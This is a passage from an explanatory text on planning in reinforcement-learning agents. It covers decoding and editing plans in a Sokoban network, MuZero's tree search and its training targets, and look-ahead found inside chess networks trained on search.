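The arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it had to push from. Within a few ticks, the map showed a longer route that worked. Such examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are qualitative and come from handmade levels. The maps also contain mistakes, more often in the agent's walking route than in the routes of the boxes.

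### Writing a different plan

The same weights can be used to edit the plan. Adding the weights for "right" to the activations in the example changes g from (2, 0) to (3, 2). The score for "right" rises to 7 while "never" stays at 4, so the probe now outputs "right". If the network uses this information, the agent should behave differently.

Bush and colleagues tested this on two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade designs. Every level had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. The routes were for the agent itself in the first set and for a box in the second. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of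 similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some arbitrary disturbances also diverted the agent. The contrast is clearest for box routes in the third layer. Erratic behaviour is unlikely to explain that contrast, because the agent had to finish the puzzle by the route the experimenters had chosen. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route.

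### Information the network does not use

A probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and tested several probes on difficult benchmark levels. They used a more precise edit, which raises the score for the desired direction to a chosen value and sets the other directions' scores to zero.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
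|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing what it read almost never had the intended effect, so the objection still applies to that probe.

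The evidence for box directions is much stronger. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box to where it could not reach a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. But once the editing stopped, the agent usually went back to a better route. The researchers had edited only one square at a time, and they suggest that activations at other squares therefore still held the old plan.

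The result for the agent's direction seems to contradict the success rates above 90% in the handmade levels. Part of the difference may come from the situations tested. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the activations for the agent's own route matter only when it is not pushing a box. The benchmark test included moves with and without pushing, while the handmade levels tested a stretch of walking without pushing.

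The interventions therefore answer the objection for box routes, and for walking routes in simple levels. They don't show that every arrow in a decoded plan affects the agent's actions. An arrow for a push thirty moves ahead could be accurate and still have no influence on the next move.

### How the network stores and extends a route

The 2025 work also showed that much of the plan can be read without the probes. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store routes. A high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information between steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly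 chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Directly editing these channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for boxes, similar to the 82.5% achieved with the probe. For the agent's own route, the rate was 53.2%, compared to 20.7% with the probe. The probe had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the route, which explains why it was better at predicting the route than at steering the agent.

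The network builds a route by first marking squares next to boxes and targets, then extending each marked piece through the weights between channels. If "right" is active on one square, a forward connection activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward connection does the same on the square to the left. Other weights let a route turn a corner. These weights encode how a move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a transition model without being trained to predict the next board.

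Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these values back along the route and erase it, which allows an alternative to form. Where two directions are active for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the experimenters removed the connections between two such directions, both routes stayed active.

This competition bears on whether the network compares plans. In 2024, the group found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search explicitly. The later work shows pieces of rival routes in the same memory and a mechanism that chooses between them. It also reports the same kinds of connections in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

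The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, but the activations of a long route are no weaker than those of a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A rollout that displayed the rewards would correctly show that the short route has the higher return, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the network compares returns when it chooses.

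Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the Sokoban agent to test automated research. They gave a group of language-model agents a trained network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published findings and disabled web access. The agents' reports recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues, according to an automated grader. The agents did better at decoding plans than at editing them, and missed the finding that routes grow from both ends. This is weak evidence as a replication because the language models may have seen the original paper in training. However, other systems using the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

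### Checking an outside rollout against the plan

An analyst can still explain DRC with a post-hoc rollout by letting the network choose actions inside a separately trained world model. Unlike the blackjack player, DRC has its own plan, so the analyst can check the rollout against that plan before the agent moves.

Suppose one box remains, at column 3, row 3, counting from the top left. Its target is at column 7, row 5, and a wall occupies column 6, row 3. The agent stands at column 2, row 6. It walks up three squares and pushes the box right twice. The wall now blocks the box, so the agent has to push it down two squares and then right two.

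The world model is faulty, and the wall disappears from its predicted pictures. In the rollout, the agent also moves up three times and right twice, but then keeps pushing right to column 7 before it pushes the box down. The table gives the direction in which the box leaves each square.

| Square (column, row) | Decoded plan | Outside rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Right | Right |
| 4, 3 | Right | Right |
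| 5, 3 | Down | Right |
| 5, 4 | Down | Never there |
| 5, 5 | Right | Never there |
| 6, 5 | Right | Never there |
| 6, 3 | Never there | Right |
| 7, 3 | Never there | Down |
| 7, 4 | Never there | Down |

The rollout would score perfectly on a test that compares the next five moves. The decoded plan shows the disagreement at the start, five moves before it appears in the agent's behaviour. Editing the plan can also change the agent's moves, but editing the rollout cannot.

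A mismatch doesn't always mean the rollout is wrong about the future. Without the wall, both routes would be possible, and the network might first plan to take the lower one, then switch to the upper one after a few more ticks. A good rollout would include that switch, because the network itself chooses the imagined actions. It would correctly predict the agent's path but differ from the network's initial plan. The probe might also have misread the activations.

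Sokoban's rules are known and deterministic, so an experimenter could separate these cases by replacing the learned world model with an exact simulator and copying the network's memory into it at the start. Any remaining mismatch would come from a change of plan or an error in the probe. Decoding the plan again at every simulated step would help show which.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) came closest in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a world model alongside DRC and ran the agent inside it for five steps. DRC did not use the world model to choose its actions. A second network then used the rollout to predict the agent's next five actions. In a separate test, the second network used DRC's internal activations instead of the rollout.

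The rollouts gave very accurate predictions when the world model was good, while the activations improved predictions only moderately over using the board and the current action alone. With a much smaller world model, the rollout predictions became less accurate, and one predicted sequence showed a box passing through a wall. Chung and colleagues scored both methods against what the agent went on to do. They did not decode a plan from the activations, so their results can't show whether an accurate rollout matched the route the network had planned.

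## MuZero: a search that chooses the action and trains the network

Unlike the Sokoban network, MuZero has a separate world model and runs it many times before each move. An experimenter can therefore find its rollouts in a search tree instead of looking for a plan in the network's activations. DeepMind's MuZero succeeded AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by searching with the exact rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced those rules with a learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games and set a record on 57 Atari video games.

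### One move, from observation to action

MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function h converts recent observations into a latent state, which the MuZero papers call a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action, called the prior, and a value, which estimates the return from that point on. In an Atari game, h takes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions and produces a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers in each square.

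The program combines these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the hidden state for the current observation, and each branch is an action. In each simulation, the search follows branches from the root until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. It then calls g for the new hidden state and f for that state's prior and value. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, and the path from the root to that state is a rollout. The path usually stops long before the game ends, so the search uses the value as an estimate of what comes later. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games.

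At each state along the path, the search takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return the search found through action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of visits to a, and N is the total visits to all actions from that state. The factor c is about 1.25 for searches of this size. An action with a high prior gets a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks as the search visits that action more, and the average return then matters more.

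After each simulation, the program updates the averages along the path, a step called backup. For example, a path might have two actions with predicted rewards of 10 and 0 and end in a state with a value of 50. The discount factor for Atari games is 0.997, so the estimated return is 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 50, or 59.7. If four earlier simulations through the same first action averaged 50, the new average is 51.9.

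When the search ends, the program picks an action with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T). The temperature T controls how strongly it favours the most visited action. In the Atari experiments, T started at 1 during training and fell in stages to 0.25.

### Two decisions with 50 simulations

In an invented maze game, the agent can go up or down at a junction. The prior is 0.8 for up and 0.2 for down, so without a search the agent would probably go up. For simplicity, every simulation through up returns a rescaled value of 0.2, and every simulation through down returns 0.7. An untried action starts with an average value of 0, and ties go to the action with the higher prior.

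The first six simulations all go up because of the prior. By then the bonus for up has shrunk enough for the search to try down, which gives a higher return. The search still visits up occasionally, when its bonus has grown again, but after 50 simulations the counts are 12 for up and 38 for down, so the search favors down even though the network's prior favored up. At a temperature of 1, the agent goes down 76% of the time, and at 0.25, 99% of the time.

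At another junction, the prior is the same, but up returns 0.60 and down returns 0.45. The counts are 45 for up and 5 for down. The agent's most likely move is up with or without the search.

| Prior for up and down | Returns for up and down | Visits to up and down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.70 | 12, 38 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 (edited) | 40, 10 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.45 | 45, 5 |
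| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.90 (edited) | 19, 31 |

In the edited rows, an experimenter changes the imagined futures. At the first junction, lowering the return for "down" to 0.2 restores the network's original choice. At the second, raising the return for "down" to 0.9 makes it the most visited action. So the action at the second junction depended on the rollouts, even though removing all of them would not have changed it. The prior could have produced that action by itself, just as the cart's habit could produce a left turn.

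Editing a single rollout may have almost no effect. If one of the 38 simulations through down had returned 0 instead of 0.7, the average for down would have been 0.68. Showing only one imagined path would therefore leave out most of what determined the choice.

### The visit counts as a training target

MuZero also uses the visit counts to train the network. At the first junction, the share of visits was 0.24 for up and 0.76 for down. The program stores these shares with the observation, and training moves the prior towards them. The policy part of the training error is the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) ln p(a), where π(a) is the share of visits and p(a) is the prior. This error is 1.28 at the first junction and would fall to 0.55 if the prior matched the visits. At the second junction, it is 0.36 and could fall only to 0.33. The network therefore has much more to learn from the first junction, where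 the search reversed the decision.

If the network learns the first target exactly and meets the same junction again with the same returns, it will start with a prior of 0.24 for up and 0.76 for down. Another 50 simulations then give 3 visits to up and 47 to down. Removing the search no longer changes the preferred move, because the network has learned the earlier reversal. Training repeats this distillation step, described earlier, so that each search improves the prior that guides later searches.

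The program also trains on imagined steps. It starts from a stored observation and runs its model forward five steps, using the actions the agent actually took. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the stored visit shares, the predicted reward with the observed one, and the predicted value with a target. In board games, the target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the discounted value the search gave the state reached after them.

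A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old observations with the latest network and uses the new visit counts for 80% of its policy updates. These repeated searches only train the policy, because the agent has already made the recorded moves.

### What search contributed in eight tasks

Because search affects both the current move and the network's training, a single test of MuZero with and without it would mix the two effects. Hamrick and colleagues separated them in 2020. They used two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), a smaller maze game (Minipacman), Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks. The control tasks were to swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run, and make a humanoid stand.

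The experiments compared several variants of MuZero that used search in different ways. The one-step variant looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets and chose actions from the policy prior. A second variant used the full search to compute training targets, but not to act. A third used one-step targets but searched when choosing actions during training, which changed the data it learned from. A fourth combined full-search targets with search during data collection, then acted from the prior at test time. Full MuZero also searched at test time.

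Hamrick and colleagues set a randomly initialised agent's score to 0% and full MuZero's to 100%. On this scale, the median score was 46.7% for the one-step variant, 68.5% with search used only for learning, 66.7% with search used only for data, and 90.3% with search used for both. Most of full MuZero's gain over the one-step variant therefore came from search during training.

| Task | Learning and data, no search at test time | Learning only | Data only |
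|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |

In six of the eight tasks, search at test time added at most about 12 percentage points. It was crucial in Acrobot and Go. In Acrobot, the score without search was a third of full MuZero's. In Go, the full agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while the agent that acted from the prior won 40%. Even in Go, training with a search limited to two steps produced a reasonably strong prior, so rollouts can be short and still useful.

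An analyst can't tell from these scores whether the search changed a particular move. An agent may score 95% without search because the search rarely reversed its choices, or because the reversals made little difference to the outcome. The analyst would have to compare the prior with the visit counts for each decision to find out. The tasks also stayed the same between training and testing, so the scores are weak evidence of how search helps when a familiar maze changes.

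### Errors on unfamiliar actions

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far MuZero's predicted rewards were from the real ones. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled state, they compared the discounted sum of real rewards with the sum the model predicted, for every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two.

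The errors were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. This fits how the model learns, since it trains only on actions the agent took. Models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and lander tasks. A search that relies on such a model may miss a good strategy because the model underestimates it. The errors also grew as the predictions covered more steps, even for the agent's own policy.

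He and colleagues then replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also replaced the value at the end of each path with the rewards from a random continuation inside the model, so that the network's value estimates would not compensate for the model's errors. With equal probabilities, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole-balancing task, but much worse than the same search with an exact simulator.

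With the real prior restored, this modified search improved on the prior alone in the pole and lander tasks, but not in Breakout. The full version of MuZero, which uses its value estimates, did better than its prior in all three, so the advantage of search in Breakout seems to depend heavily on the estimates at the ends of the paths. In the pole task, the prior also reduced errors in the predicted rewards by keeping the search close to the agent's usual actions.

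Hamrick and colleagues had found a related problem in the value estimates. They gave trained agents a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries all the actions at one depth before going deeper, and had them take the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, five simulations were enough to try each of the five actions once, yet the agent did much worse than when it acted from the prior. Performance collapsed even when an exact simulator supplied the next states. A perfect transition model can't prevent this failure if f overestimates the value of the states that follow a bad action.

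### Asking what would have happened otherwise

MuZero's tree appears well suited to explaining why the agent did not take another action, because it contains rollouts for several actions. At the second junction, the search visited down five times and found an average return of 0.45, compared with 0.60 for up. These figures accurately describe what the search compared, even if the real return for down would have been higher.

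If the agent also had a third move, back, with a prior of only 0.01, the search would never try it. By the end of the search, back would score about 0.09, compared with about 0.75 for each of the other two moves. The tree would contain no rollout for back, so the agent would go up without predicting what would happen if it turned back. The average of 0 stored for back would be only a starting value.

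An analyst can still run the model forward from the third move. This rollout is post-hoc because it did not influence the decision, even though it comes from MuZero's own model. It is also likely to be inaccurate, given what He and colleagues found about unlikely actions. The agent never made this prediction itself, so a user who sees a predicted return of 0.9 would be wrong to conclude that the agent knowingly gave up a better option. Turning back might have led straight to a ghost.

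To find out what would have happened, the analyst can run the forced move in the game itself or in an exact simulator. The run should continue until the outcome is clear, because f's value estimate after an unusual move may also be wrong. The analyst must also decide whether MuZero should search again at each later step or follow its prior. The two can lead to different moves, as they do at the first junction.

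### Why the rollouts are not pictures

Each rollout in the maze includes a series of hidden states as well as actions, rewards and values. The hidden states are not predicted screens, and none of the three training errors compares them with an image. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require a hidden state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the real state of the game. If the colour of the maze walls has no effect on rewards, values or good moves, the network can discard it.

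Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model can support good decisions even if it reconstructs pixels poorly, while a visually accurate model can fail if it misses something that affects the reward. MuZero is trained to learn a value-equivalent model, but the errors He and colleagues measured show that the model it learns is not fully value-equivalent.

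Researchers add a decoder to turn a rollout into pictures or board positions. MuZero's search chooses a move without receiving these pictures, so adding a ghost to one would not change the visit counts. The hidden states help select the action, but the decoder only interprets them post hoc.

Other recent systems also plan without imagined pictures. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) built a controller that runs its plan through a latent world model, compares the predicted latent states with the latent state of a goal image, and revises the plan a fixed number of times before acting. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes a model with a reversible encoder, which can be run backwards to turn a latent state into an image without a separate interpreter. Planning takes place in the latent states, so the images are optional.

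### Decoding the search tree

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) decoded MuZero's hidden states into images for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They compared these images with the real observations after up to 20 imagined steps. In the board games, the positions were accurate for the first few steps and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari images got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects, but followed the real game reasonably well for five steps, the number used in training.

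In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when it received the hidden state of a real observation, with no imagined steps. The agent may still have kept track of the ball, because the hidden state might contain its position in a form that the decoder never learned to use. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so its errors also changed the hidden states. These were therefore not quite the states that an ordinary MuZero would have learned. Playing strength was similar overall, with the decoder agents slightly stronger in the board games and mixed results in Atari. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that requiring the agent to reconstruct observations left performance mostly unchanged. One exception was Acrobot with search used only for learning,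 where the agent began to earn rewards.

In the Breakout tests, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder's error in training. The decoded images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The agents' scores showed no clear trend, so better images were not a sign of stronger play.

They also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree. Of the ten nodes they show, five are positions that can't occur in a real game. In one, a player puts a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completes five in a row after Black has already won. MuZero blocks illegal moves only at the root and doesn't stop its search when an imagined game ends, so its trees normally contain such positions. The decoded pictures of these positions are blurred.

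White's impossible win in these pictures did not change the predicted result, and the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result after a game has finished. When the search chooses a move, the predicted value of such a position matters more than whether the position makes sense, so the pictures alone don't show whether the search has broken down.

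Averaging also limits the damage from bad predictions. In Go, the value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average along a path was more accurate than a single estimate from deep in the tree. If one value is 0.2 too high and another is 0.1 too low, their average is only 0.05 too high. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the errors tended to be in the same direction, though an equal overestimate for every action would not change how the actions rank. Even with averaging, scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search ran for thousands of simulations.

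A decoded picture can suggest what to test. If it shows a ghost in the lower corridor, an experimenter could look for a change to the hidden state that removes the ghost from the picture, make that change in the search tree, and rerun the rest of the search. If the action "down" then received more visits than before, that would be evidence that the search used the information the decoder displayed as a ghost. As with the Sokoban edits, the experimenter would need to compare the result with the effects of random changes of similar size.

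## Chess networks trained on search and played without it

MuZero runs its search before every move, even after its network has learned much of what earlier searches found. An engineer can also drop the search after training and let the network play alone. Several Go and chess programs exist both with and without search, so researchers can measure how much strength the network keeps on its own. Explaining a particular move is harder without search, because an analyst can run the search afterward, but the lines of play it produces had no part in the network's choice.

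### An apprentice and an expert

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a training procedure called expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move in one pass, and the expert is a tree search. The apprentice plays against itself to supply positions, and the expert searches each one. A new apprentice then learns to predict the results of those searches. The next expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to examine first, so a better network makes a better search, which provides better training data.

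They tested the parts of this loop on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The expert ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 searched positions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. A search guided by the apprentice then beat the unguided search in 97% of games, although running the network halved the search's speed. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

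Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets. The first is the move the search chose, a*, with the loss −ln p(a*), where p is the network's probability. The second is each move's share of the search's visits, with the cross-entropy loss that MuZero uses. If there are two moves and the network gives 40% to the one the search prefers, the first loss is 0.92 whether the visits split 5,200 to 4,800 or 9,900 to 100. The part of the second loss that training could remove is 0.03 in the close case and 0.86 in the clear one, so the network learns most from its serious mistakes.

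Early in training, networks trained on the two targets predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, uses a similar loop, except that the search itself plays the training games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give its loss as

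l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the cross-entropy loss again, where π is the search's probabilities. The third penalizes large weights θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the training target leaves out

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

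Suppose a search finds this mate and spends 90 of its 100 simulations on the knight move. The training target is then 0.9 for the knight move and 0.1 for the alternatives. A second search never tries the rook move, but its value network overrates the position after the capture, so this search also spends 90 simulations on the knight move. The two targets are identical, so the network receives the same correction whether the search found the mate or reached the right move by mistake.

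Anthony and colleagues note that a list of numbers well under one kilobyte can summarise a search. For their Hex board, the list has one four-byte number per cell, so 324 bytes replace the record of 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero adds the winner of the game, but neither the list nor the winner shows which lines the search examined.

Some lines reach the training data because the players go on to play them. If Black takes the knight, the next position gets its own search and its own target, which favours the rook move. The network then trains on each position in the combination separately, and the loss doesn't require it to connect them. It may still learn to work out such combinations, since that would help it predict the targets.

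### Strength without search

Silver and colleagues trained their larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. The network had therefore learned much of what the searches found, but, rated 2,130 points lower, it would almost never beat the full program.

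In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled a different kind of teacher, Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that combines search with a small evaluation network. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They then used a formula to convert each evaluation into a chance of winning, with a one-pawn advantage worth about 59%.

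They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these percentages. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, it scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without generating any future positions. Its Lichess rating in blitz (fast games) was 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament and a test of 10,000 puzzles. The tournament ratings are on a separate scale from AlphaGo Zero's.

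| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

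Memorisation can't account for the transformer's puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The transformer was still 412 points weaker than its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is not yet achievable.

Some of the transformer's failures come from information missing from the training data. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves, but the training data recorded every such mate as a 100% chance of winning. In one game, a smaller version of the transformer could have forced mate in three moves but chose a line that took five. The network doesn't remember its earlier choices, so it may switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. As a remedy, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the best five moves all scored above 99%, so the player did use some search,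 but only in positions it was already winning.

The network also can't detect when a position has occurred before, so it can draw by threefold repetition accidentally. A rule added by hand catches a move that would cause the draw immediately, but the network can't plan to avoid being forced into one. A chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely than humans do.

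### Putting the lines back

A model can be trained to produce the lines a search explored as well as the search's result. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on games written as text. Given a position and a move, the model can write out the next position, so it serves as a world model as well as a player.

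In external search, a separate program runs a tree search and uses the model to predict positions and values. The model's estimated chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are approximate because they rely on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, which the model's search is too slow to play. The rollouts in this search select the action the same way MuZero's do.

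For internal search, Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the model to write its own. The model writes moves, the resulting positions and their values, and then its final choice. In one position, it first rates moving the queen to d6 highest. It then examines its top three moves one step further and switches to capturing on g6 with the queen, the only winning move. The model plays better when prompted to write a larger tree.

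These written lines are conditioning rollouts, because the network generates its final move with them as input. It plays better with larger trees, which suggests that it uses the lines. A more direct test would be to lower the written value of the capture on g6, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and see whether the network goes back to d6.

### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network

Most distilled chess networks don't output intermediate reasoning, so researchers have to examine their activations for signs of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network was trained on searches run by an earlier Leela model. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each square of the board.

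The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in the knight puzzle is the rook to h4. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, in a way that changed the strong network's answer a lot and the weak network's answer only a little. They then ran the strong network on the original board but replaced the activations of one square with those from the altered board, a method called activation patching.

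In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The paper compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which both matter for obvious reasons. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

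The researchers also found that an attention head in layer 12, a component that copies information between squares, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the drop. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy from the network's activations, but only 15% from those of an untrained copy.

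This is good evidence that the network uses the third move to choose the first in many difficult positions. It doesn't show that the network does this in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for comparisons between lines of play in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the two lines compete. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe predicted the seventh poorly. The results varied greatly with the pattern of moves. Cruz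 concludes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or has learned sophisticated patterns.

### Finding the mate and playing another move

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations of each layer of Leela's network directly into the part that outputs moves, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer gave the right solution but the final output did not.

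They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these positions and got similar results. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They tested this explanation by shifting the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while shifts in random directions helped much less. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third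 of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The shift may therefore make the network more aggressive in general rather than correct one specific error. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism.

They also checked whether the training target was at fault by rerunning the kind of search that produces it on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network's choice therefore differs from the search's in almost all of them. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have favoured the correct move.

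### Rerunning the teacher's search to explain a move

Suppose the network plays knight to g6, and an analyst reruns the search it was trained on to explain why. The search also prefers the knight move, and its main line ends with the rook's mate on h4. The mate explains why the search prefers the move. If similar positions occurred in training, the search also helps explain why training pushed the network towards such moves. But the network may have learned only that a knight check near a cornered king tends to work. The rerun can't show whether the network used the mate, because the rerun's rollouts are post-hoc with respect to the network's move.

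The analyst also has to rerun the version of the teacher that produced the training data. In expert iteration, the teacher changes every round, so a search guided by the finished network played no part in training it. With Stockfish as the teacher, a search longer than the original 50 milliseconds may find lines that had no effect on the training data.

When student and teacher disagree, the rerun explains a move the student didn't play. In an invented position, White's only moves are a queen sacrifice that lets White give mate with a rook on the next turn and a king move to a safer square.

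| | Queen sacrifice | King move |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 6% | 94% |
| Teacher's share of visits | 93% | 7% |
| Teacher's share after an edit that hides the mate | 5% | 95% |
| Student's probabilities after the same edit | 6% | 94% |

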